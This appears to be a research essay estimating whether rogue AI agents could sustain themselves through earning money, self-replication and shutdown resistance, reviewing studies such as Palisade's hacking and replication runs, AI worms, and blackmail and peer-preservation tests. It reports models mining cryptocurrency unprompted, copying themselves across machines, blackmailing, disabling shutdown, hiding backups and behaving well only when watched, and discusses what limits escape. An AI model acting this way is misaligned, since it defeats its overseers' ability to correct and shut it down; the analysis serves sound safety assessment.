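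Agents can also earn money from flaws lawfully, since many companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting them. *BountyBench* (2025) valued agents' findings at the rewards that companies had paid for the same flaws. Agents told what type of flaw to look for found flaws worth $8,830. An agent competing for live rewards wouldn't normally get that hint, and would have to report each flaw before anyone else did.

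Average gains can also hide rare windfalls. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, two flaws accounted for 92% of the money that agents could have taken from 19 contracts. Most agents that lived off such flaws might go broke while one became rich. At October's prices, $1 million would rent a server with eight H100s for about five years. An agent with that much money could outlast most attempts to wait it out even if its loop had a gain well below 1, much as a lake can stay murky for decades on the phosphorus already in its mud. An assessor should therefore check how much money an agent holds as well as how much it earns.

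### Mining cryptocurrency without instructions

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the best-known case of an AI system acquiring resources without being told to. While a team was training a model called ROME on Alibaba's cloud service, the cloud's firewall reported attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the times of the alerts matched episodes in its training records when the agent was calling tools and running code.

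According to the paper, the agent used some of the chips assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency and, in another instance, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them. The team attributes the behaviour to side effects of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results.

This is good evidence that an agent can start to divert resources without being told to, although it rests on the team's own reading of logs. It is not evidence of a resource loop, because the account doesn't mention how much the agent mined, who could have spent the proceeds, or any purchase of more computing. It also doesn't establish that the agent was mining to get money for some other goal, as Omohundro's argument would predict. Mining programs are common in the code and text that models learn from,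 so an agent trying out many actions might start one without any plan for the proceeds.

Mining cryptocurrency would be a poor way to pay rent on chips. If it reliably earned more than a chip's rent, the chip's owner would mine instead of renting it out. Mining is profitable when someone else pays for the hardware, as the team training ROME unknowingly did. The diverted chips were an external input, and the mining would have ended with the training run. An agent that kept breaking into new machines would escape this limit, but that would be part of the copying loop.

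### Can sellers refuse to supply computing?

AI safety researchers disagree about how hard it would be to stop an agent with money from buying computing. Those who think it would be fairly easy argue that an agent leaves more traces as it does more work and rents more servers, which makes it easier to notice. They think theft and fraud are hard to prevent, but that people can stop the agent from spending the proceeds on computing.

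Others reply that there are too many sellers and too many untracked chips. One participant in this debate had just rented three servers with eight H100s each, without an identity check. The market is scattered. In October, EconoTimes cited advertised rates from 34 providers. Some sellers aren't in the rental business. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that AI start-ups have quietly been offering spare servers through brokers.

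New American restrictions on supplying computing to Chinese users offer a partial test of whether providers could cut off an AI that buys its own computing. The Ukrainian-language report *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the head of one computing company as saying that providers had cut ties with Chinese customers. So the industry can drop a class of customers within weeks when the law requires it. But suppliers mostly knew who those customers were, and an agent posing as an ordinary small business would be harder to identify.

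Even researchers who doubt that anyone could shut down every rogue agent tend to accept that governments and companies could keep such agents away from most of the world's chips. Larger models would also make agents easier to notice. A model with ten trillion parameters would need at least eight linked H100 servers, at about $175 an hour, and an order of that size is more noticeable than an order for a single machine.

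Partial blocking can be enough, because it raises the price an agent pays. In the illustrative case with a gain of 1.2, the agent keeps $24 for each hour of a $20 server. If careful sellers turn it away and a careless one charges $25, the gain drops below 1. An agent with a gain of 3 could easily pay the higher price. The effect of refusals therefore depends on how profitable the agent is, and the real-world tests so far suggest that its profit margin would be small.

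### What competition does to earnings

A rogue agent would have to compete with lawful businesses for chips, and with many of them for customers. In 2026 both kinds of competition made it harder to profit from renting chips to sell AI work. Сизов cites figures from the price tracker Ornn that show the hourly rent of a B200 chip rising from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December. Another tracker, SemiAnalysis, shows a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. Meanwhile, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell sharply because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

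An agent that bought tokens would benefit from the price war, but so would every competitor. Its customers could also do more of the work themselves. An economist quoted by Phillips says that businesses can now do a lot of work with a fairly cheap model, and that the heaviest users are slowing their spending growth the most.

Competition is a more general reason to expect thin margins. If a server running an open-weight model earned much more than its rent, lawful companies would rent more servers to run the same model, pushing rents up and earnings down. A rogue agent would face the same market with the added costs of hiding. If a lawful company had a gain of 1.1, an agent with the same business that lost 20% of its earnings to freezes would have a gain of 0.88.

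The argument has gaps. A company has to pay staff and investors out of its margin, while an agent has no staff or investors to pay. An agent willing to steal can also enter markets that lawful companies avoid, though it would compete there with human criminals who use the same models. Markets also take time to adjust, so the first agents with a new skill might earn well for a few months.

In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three models ran simulated vending machines alone and then in competition at one location. Under competition, GPT-6 Sol's average final balance fell from $14,428 to $10,530, and the three models' combined balance fell by 22%. The drop would probably be larger with thousands of agents, since three make a very small market.

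Like recycling from lake sediment, and unlike file copying, the resource loop should level off as it grows. Each additional server has to rely on customers who are harder to win or flaws that are harder to exploit, until the gain falls to 1 and growth stops. Competition is more likely to keep such an operation small than to end it, because a small one may find a niche. A server with eight H100s costs about $530 a day, which many small human businesses can earn, but Fable's five businesses together took in about $220 a day and spent more than twice that on advertising and other costs.

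## Testing the copying loop: does each copy replace itself?

An AI system self-replicates when it sets up another working copy of itself. If each copy sets up more than one new copy on average, the loop's gain is above 1, and the copying can continue without the person or fault that started it, even if the original is deleted.

Experiments in 2026 showed that agents can copy themselves from machine to machine without help. The experiments provide much weaker evidence about whether copies outside a laboratory could appear faster than people remove them.

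### What an agent copies

An agent can copy its weights, software and instructions to another machine with suitable hardware. The new copy runs without the original, so people have to find and disable every copy. If the weights are also on a public website, they will still be there after people delete all the running copies.

Other agents copy everything except the model. A commenter on the essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes such an agent as code, a memory system, prompts and a persona. It relies on a model run by a company, which can stop all the copies by refusing to serve them, provided it can tell them from ordinary customers. The company loses that power if the agent can switch to another company or to an open-weight model. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies a related process, in which instructions spread through files that agents store and then read automatically.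 Because those files persist in storage, anyone cleaning up has to remove them too.

People can also launch more copies, but these are external input and stop coming when people stop launching them. Experiments often mix such launches with real self-replication, because the researchers' software starts a copy that an agent has only prepared.

A model could in principle reproduce by training a successor instead of copying a file. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small language models can do this and that selection improves them over generations. Training a successor is still technically and economically infeasible for large models. Copying a file is much cheaper, but an exact copy is no better at copying than its parent, so the loop's gain can't rise through evolution unless agents alter themselves.

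### The reproduction number

Suppose each attempt to make a copy succeeds with probability p, and a copy makes k attempts before somebody removes it. The reproduction number, which is the gain of the copying loop, is then:

R = p × k

The loop grows only when k, the number of attempts each copy makes, is greater than 1/p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. If 6% succeed, each copy has to make at least 17 attempts. If 33% succeed, four attempts are enough, but three produce an average of only 0.99 new copies (R = 0.99), so the number of copies slowly declines.

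An attempt should count as a success only if the new copy can make further copies. A copy that answers questions but can't get onto another machine produces no copies in the next round. The value of k depends on how long a copy survives, how long an attempt takes and how many targets it can reach.

Because R is an average, a small population can die out by chance even when R is above 1. With p at 33% and k at 4, R is 1.32, yet a population that starts from one copy would still die out about 45% of the time. A population that starts from ten copies would die out only about 0.03% of the time. Defenders therefore gain a lot by acting while there are only a few copies.

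### Tests before 2026

In the first widely reported tests, agents already had access to the place they were copying themselves to. Researchers at Fudan University found that an open-weight model from Meta made running copies of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba did so in 90%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of that work, pointed to gaps in its statistics. In a later study by Pan and colleagues at Fudan, a smaller Alibaba model succeeded 70% of the time, again with direct access to the target. Outside a test, an agent would first have to rent a machine or break into one, so these success rates cover only the last part of the process.

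RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers more of the process, with separate tests for obtaining resources, acquiring model weights, installing them on a new machine and keeping access to it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven leading models on the benchmark. The models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

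The best model in the original RepliBench study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. But a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. For a single task, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries corresponds to only about a 7% chance per try. So p can be low for the whole process even when scores on the separate tasks are high.

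### The Palisade experiments

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested the whole process in more than 1,000 runs, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In each run, the researchers told an agent to break into a target machine and install a model there, along with the software and instructions that would make it an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

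The open-weight models copied their own weights. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI run on their developers' servers and could not do this, so they copied the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The main experiments were chains of "hops", in which a copy from one hop attacked a new target in the next.

| Model and hop | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
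|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first hop | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first hop | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second hop | 114 | 0 | 10 | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third hop | 421 | 327 | 6 | 6% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4, copying Qwen | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, copying Qwen | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4, copying Qwen | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

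At the third hop, a copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself by the usual figure, which excludes refusals, and about 70 if refusals count as failures. Counting refusals makes sense for a model with its original training, but less sense for one that a criminal has retrained. Even the original models refused inconsistently, depending on how the researchers worded the task.

Breaking in was fairly easy in this set-up, and most of the failures came afterwards, when the model had to be installed on an unfamiliar machine. Progress at that step was rapid. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced 29 from 35 successful break-ins.

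But the 81% for Opus 4.6 can't serve as p in the copying loop, because the copies it makes are Qwen models, which then succeed at Qwen's rate. Opus is an external input to the loop. Air and colleagues use the result more sensibly, as an estimate of what open-weight models may be able to do as they catch up.

Results from the first hop may not predict later ones. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control more often at the second and third hops than at the first, but the share of those break-ins that produced a working copy fell from 30% to 9% and then 7%. The copies may have been slightly worse at copying than their parents, though the targets also changed between hops, which could also explain the drop. If the success rate kept falling with every generation, the population would eventually die out, even if it grew quickly at first.

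In most runs, Palisade's software saved each successful copy and launched it for the next hop, so the process still depended partly on people. In a stricter variant, the agent itself started its successor. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B managed this in two of 32 runs, again 6%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%, so a copy might need between five and 58 attempts on average to start one successor.

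Palisade also ran one chain with no help after the first instruction. Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy launching the next. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Palisade then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

This chain shows that several generations of unaided copying are possible, but not that they are likely. If each hop succeeded a third of the time, only one chain in 27 would get through three hops without a failure. Each copy also had exactly one target, so R could not have exceeded 1.

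### How much the laboratory helped

Air and colleagues report that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, which would allow 240 to 480 attempts. Even with p at 6%, R would be between 14 and 29, and the number of copies would grow very quickly. But this assumes that every copy has hundreds of targets as convenient as Palisade's.

The agents had instructions to replicate, and AISI saw no spontaneous attempts to do so in its own tests. This is good reason to doubt that an agent would start such a loop by itself, but much weaker evidence that the loop would stop once someone started it. Each agent in the unaided chain passed its instructions on to the next, so one person's instruction could continue to spread after that person was no longer involved.

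The targets' lack of protection matters more for R. Each target had one easily exploited flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where they would rarely be on a real machine. The agents also knew which machine to attack. In a real network, an agent would waste many attempts on machines with no flaw it could use, and each failure would give defenders another chance to notice it.

All the targets also had enough disk space and suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two H100 GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. An agent with money could rent a machine instead, but only as long as its earnings covered the rent.

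Suppose that one reachable machine in 100 can run the model, and that an agent learns which one only by making a full attempt. The 33% success rate then falls to 0.33%, and a copy needs about 300 attempts. The 6% rate falls to 0.06%, and a copy needs almost 1,700. At Palisade's speed, the 240 to 480 attempts that fit into ten days would give these values:

| Success rate on a suitable machine | R if every machine is suitable | R if one in 100 is suitable |
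|---|---|---|
| 33% | 79 to 158 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| 6% | 14 to 29 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

The reduction in R is smaller if agents can search quickly. An agent that could reject an unsuitable machine in one minute would have time for about 100 attempts on suitable ones in ten days, which would bring R back to 6 even with a 6% success rate. If only one suitable machine in 100 also had a flaw that the agent could exploit, R would fall to 0.06. Small changes in assumptions about the search therefore affect R more than the difference between the best and worst models in Palisade's tests.

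Moving a model might also shorten a copy's life. Experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect transfers of hundreds of gigabytes to look suspicious on a monitored company network. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine in places that work with AI, which are also the places with GPUs. Each side is probably right about some networks, and an agent may be able to hide most easily on the networks with the most GPUs.

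### Machines that borrow a model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) weakens the assumption that every target needs its own GPU. The researchers built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between computers, around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. On a machine without a GPU, the worm installs only the agent software, which sends its requests to a copy of the model on another captured machine.

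The team released the worm 15 times, for a week each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. It copied itself to 20.4 of them on average and reached up to seven generations. Break-in attempts succeeded 44% of the time, and 88% of successful break-ins led to a new copy. The chance that an attempt produced a new copy, p, was therefore roughly 39%, so a copy would need three attempts to replace itself on average.

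This success rate is higher than Qwen's in Palisade's tests, but the worm had more help. The researchers had written special tools for installing copies, because the model often made mistakes when installing them unaided. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and nobody defended the network or removed copies. The test shows that copies can keep making copies when nobody interferes, but it couldn't measure how many each agent makes before removal.

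Even without defenders, the number of copies grew roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as the easy targets ran out. Growth would have accelerated if each new copy had made further copies as fast as its parent did. Copies that share models and targets may interfere with one another, so a forecast that doubles the population at a fixed interval could be far too high.

The week-long main runs also fail the zero-inflow test, because Guan and colleagues supplied the model from a shared pool of GPUs, so the worm didn't depend on the GPUs it captured. In a separate test, the worm set up a working model and a new agent on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The parts of a self-sustaining process therefore work, but the main runs did not test them together without the outside supply.

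Machines without GPUs can contribute to the loop by using a model that runs on a machine with one. If one machine with a GPU serves nine without, and all ten make attempts at the same pace, the 300 attempts in the earlier example fall to 30 per machine. In practice the helpers would have to share one model, which would slow them down. Defenders could also target the machines with GPUs, since cutting off all of them would leave the rest unable to plan anything.

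Guan and colleagues designed the worm to switch to another GPU machine when one disappears, so removing a single machine would not stop it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that a widely spread worm of this type might outlast its original attacker. The paper adds that people could still block the worm's routes by dividing networks, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching flaws.

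### Copies on household devices

In October, Anthropic researchers asked whether an AI worm could do without GPUs. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) looked at internet-connected household devices, which are plentiful and often poorly secured. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

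*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that a 26-billion-parameter model split across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent that needed 50,000 tokens to make one copy would occupy all 15 boxes for about a day and a half.

The spreading test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate.

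Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports objections from Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ. He points out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no password. Of these points, the missing password most weakens any estimate of p, and the researchers call their results an upper bound. They also acknowledge that nobody yet has "a full rogue replicator".

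One result suggests that copying could get easier in later generations. When small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The worm studied by Guan and colleagues shared passwords between its copies, which could have a similar effect. If p rises as copies accumulate, the loop might sustain itself only at a scale that small laboratory tests don't reach.

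Household devices are slow, but their owners rarely inspect them. If each attempt to copy itself took a day and a copy survived for a year, the loop would grow with a success rate of only 0.28%. At the same pace, a copy on a company server that somebody cleaned after ten days would need a success rate above 10%. Slow copying on neglected devices may therefore be more likely to become self-sustaining than fast copying on powerful servers.

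It would also be much weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that Kimwolf, an ordinary network of more than two million infected devices, would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips. Renting that much computing power costs about $110 an hour at October's prices. Internet providers would also be able to see large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and could cut off the affected customers, though they might not do so over a slow television box.

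Anthropic advises people to make their systems harder to infect but also to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). The study doesn't show that replicators would persist. The best evidence that software can persist comes from much simpler programs.

### Why old worms are hard to get rid of

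Conficker, a computer worm that used no AI, began to spread in November 2008 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. It infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies and internet authorities blocked the web addresses it used to receive orders, and its makers abandoned it. Yet Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later.

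Conficker persisted without a plan and without anyone running it. The number of infected machines fell slowly, and the national centres that several countries set up to help people clean their machines had no visible effect on the decline. Differences in infection levels between countries had more to do with how developed their computing was and how much unlicensed software people used. Owners who updated or replaced old computers probably reduced infections more than any campaign against the worm did.

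A shrinking population of this kind has an R below 1, so it isn't self-sustaining, but it can still last a long time. If R is 0.5 and copies survive for a day on average, the population halves about every day and a half. If they survive for a year, it takes nearly 17 months to halve. Someone who knows only that copies still exist therefore can't tell whether the loop is sustaining itself or slowly fading.

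Whether a worm sustains itself or dies out depends on what happens to cleaned machines. In the simplest standard epidemic model, if people clean infected machines but leave them open to reinfection, a worm with an initial R of 1.5 settles at a level where a third of all vulnerable machines are infected at any time. If people patch each machine as they clean it, the worm runs out of targets and disappears.

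Patching works well against ordinary worms because each carries a fixed set of attacks. Guan and colleagues note that repairing the few flaws a worm exploits has been enough to interrupt its spread, although WannaCry and NotPetya caused enormous damage in 2017 through a flaw whose patch was already months old. If one flaw is patched, an AI worm could look for another in the same machine. Guan and colleagues tested an agent on machines with planted flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. Using published descriptions of the flaws, the agent took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

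Older worms spread more slowly as the one flaw they relied on became rarer. An AI worm might not slow down in this way, because it could switch to other flaws. It would run out of targets only if people fixed flaws faster than new ones became known, or kept vulnerable machines out of its reach. But a worm that has to run a language model is more likely to be noticed, because it uses far more memory and processing power than Conficker, which was small enough to sit unnoticed on an old office computer for years.

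## Testing resistance to shutdown

A copy that can delay its own removal has more time to copy itself, so resistance to shutdown would strengthen the copying loop. Resistance could also form its own loop, but only if surviving one shutdown attempt made the next one less likely to succeed.

Since 2025, researchers have found many situations in which AI models resist shutdown or replacement. Nearly all of their tests cover a single attempt, so they provide more evidence about whether models resist than about whether resistance reinforces itself. A system can also stay on without resisting, because people are reluctant to switch off something useful. The evidence for this comes from ordinary business.

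### When an obstacle becomes a loop

Suppose each attempt to shut a system down has a 50% chance of success. The system then has about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten attempts. If it resists more skilfully and each attempt has only a 10% chance of success, people need ten attempts on average instead of two, but they still eventually succeed if they keep trying.

If each failed shutdown attempt halves the chance that the next one works, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, the system has about a 29% chance of surviving for good, however many attempts people make. If each failure cuts the chance of success by only a tenth, the system's chance of surviving drops to about 0.3%, so a weak loop has almost the same result as no loop.

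A failed shutdown attempt could help the system survive the next one. The system might use the extra time to place copies elsewhere or obtain more access, learn how its operators work, or win over people who then object to another attempt. But operators also learn from failure. If their chance of success starts at 20% and doubles after each failed attempt, the system has less than a 10% chance of surviving three attempts. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the system or its operators gain more from a failed attempt.

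### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would run a script to switch it off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

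GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 had a task to finish and no instruction to put shutdown first. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% once the message added that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a different result for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting. The position of the instruction may explain the difference, because Palisade Research also tried putting it in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Palisade's *Help keep AI under human control* concludes that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt.

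Thorstad advises against reading much into these results. They come from one task in which no serious harm was possible, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one of the 13 models. The test also provides little evidence about a self-sustaining loop, because a model that disabled the script only got to answer a few more maths problems, and its operator could still have cut the power.

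### Were the instructions just unclear?

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, describe a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model went straight on to the step that would shut it down.

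| What the model knew | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| The request to shut down came only after the task was finished | 100% |

The third version also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, interpreting this as what shutdown required. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time with the clearer versions too. Gemini's written reasoning supports the researchers' explanation. In 89% of the runs where it had advance warning and still didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

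Palisade's researchers listed ambiguity among the possible causes but said it "can't be the whole explanation", Live Science reports. Their own clearer instructions had reduced resistance without eliminating it. The DeepMind team also tried Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than their own, so small differences in phrasing clearly matter a lot.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the outcome, and not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad compares an agent that does care about interfering to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The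 theorem would not apply to an agent with a similar respect for requests, and the models in DeepMind's test behaved as if they had that respect.

A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the finding does not resolve the main worry. A model that blocks shutdown to finish its maths problems is reasoning as the standard theory predicts, because staying on helps with almost any task. Clear instructions outweigh that reasoning for now, but nobody can list every unwanted action in advance. One of the researchers replied that a model that takes its goals from its instructions is much less dangerous than one with a lasting goal of its own, since operators can add a rule that shutdown takes priority.

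The DeepMind result is good news for an ordinary company, which can fix the problem by adding one sentence to the agent's instructions. This fix is much weaker once control is lost, because it works only if the person who writes the instructions wants the agent to stop. In Palisade's unaided copying chain, each agent passed on an instruction to replicate. A criminal who started such a chain could leave out the rule about shutdown, or instruct the agents to resist it.

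### Models that face replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study gave models access to the email of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that a manager planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate, at 96%.

Most of the models still resorted to blackmail in some runs when they had no assigned goal and the replacement model shared their priorities. This result is the best reply to the ambiguity objection, because the models had no unfinished task that competed with the shutdown. Anthropic was unsure of the cause but suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and doubt that the scenario was real.

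DeepMind researchers revisited the question in March 2026 and found that scheming of this sort came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Without such language, which businesses hardly ever use, the scheming almost disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with blackmail by models that had no assigned goal, though differences between models and scenarios may explain it. But explicit warnings did not completely stop the blackmail in Anthropic's study, as *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* points out.

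Milder resistance may be more common and harder to notice. In one independent variant of the scenario, Opus 4 blackmailed someone in one of 30 runs, but it accepted the planned change without trying to subvert it in only about half. It often invented technical details to argue that the change was unsafe. A busy manager could easily mistake these arguments for sound advice and postpone the change.

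Successful blackmail could contribute to a feedback loop, because the model could use the same threat again. It could also backfire, since a manager who reported it would give everyone else a strong reason to switch the model off. The study's scenario ended too early to show which was more likely.

### Models that protect other models

If agents protect one another, shutting them down could get harder as their number grows. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models in scenarios where one model had to grade another or manage the server that held the other model's weights. Doing the job faithfully would have led to the other model's shutdown. All eight models prevented this in some runs, though nobody had asked them to.

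Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a peer it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly, called the shutdown unethical, and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 1% of the time when it was alone and 31% of the time when it knew of a peer. This is the most relevant result for a feedback loop because, if it held for larger groups, each additional agent would make the others harder to switch off.

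Even if each agent rarely interferes with a shutdown, interference can be likely when there are many agents. If each of 50 agents independently has a 2% chance of interfering, the chance that at least one will is about 64%. Copies of one model, though, would probably tend to interfere together or not at all. People can avoid much of the problem by not giving agents control over each other's shutdown.

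A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in five models but not its size. GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the original figures, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash in its original set-up, which suggests that Google had changed the model in the meantime. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to the model's current behaviour.

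The replication also replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the human and the AI at rates that didn't differ significantly. This counts against a special loyalty among AI systems and suggests a more general unwillingness to harm a colleague. Either motive would make it harder for an operator to get an honest assessment.

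### Newer models, in tests and in use

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. The company now thinks the behaviour came mostly from the text models first learn from, and that chat-based safety training had failed to suppress it in agents. In one experiment, training on examples of good conduct reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to 3%.

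The blackmail rate of zero may be misleading, because models can recognize that they are being tested. The Haiku 4.5 system card, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), omits the full results because the model often remarked that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7%. That is still far below 96%, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than the zero implies.

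Training can also change the form of a behaviour without removing it. The peer-preservation replication followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The rate at which it moved weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but the rate at which it behaved well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, and the total across all measured behaviours hardly changed. Someone testing only for moved weights would have concluded that the training had worked. This evidence comes from only one small model.

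Developers acknowledge that tests don't fully predict how models behave in use. After real cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of runs, often because they were overeager.

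One simulation by Lynch and colleagues comes closer than the others to testing a second attempt to resist shutdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro played an agent whose instructions told it to accept shutdown gracefully. When its operator began to close it down, it backed up its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it took down the visible request for copies but made another backup, which it decided not to disclose.

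By resisting the first shutdown attempt, the agent could have made a second one harder, because strangers might by then have held copies of its files that the operator couldn't delete. The files contained the agent's memory but not its weights, so Google could still have stopped it by refusing to run the model. Lynch and colleagues were searching for misbehaviour, so the case shows that an agent can act this way but not how often it would.

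There is little public evidence of AI models resisting shutdown unprompted outside of tests. The clearest case appeared in October in 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese report on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed. An internal model assisting a researcher read in the company's chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, then dropped the idea. It left handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key. After receiving the key, it moved itself to the new environment.

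Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this to be misalignment, but warned that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other failures more serious. The model did what a conscientious employee would do before a computer upgrade. But after the shutdown it still had its notes, along with a key it hadn't had before. A faulty agent could keep its notes and gain a key in the same way, with its operator's help.

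### When people don't want to switch it off

An AI system can keep running without resisting shutdown if the people in charge depend on it too much to switch it off. The longer an organisation uses the system, the more work it hands over and the fewer staff remember how to do that work. Shutting the system down then becomes more disruptive, so managers delay it, and the continued use deepens the dependence.

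The strength of this loop depends on how much new dependence builds up while people are trying to leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs six months to move its work elsewhere and keeps using the system in the meantime. If each month of use adds half a month to the move, the move takes 12 months. If it adds 0.9 months, the move takes five years, and if it adds a month or more, the company never finishes. A ban on new uses of the system brings the move back to six months and may be easier to agree on than an immediate shutdown.

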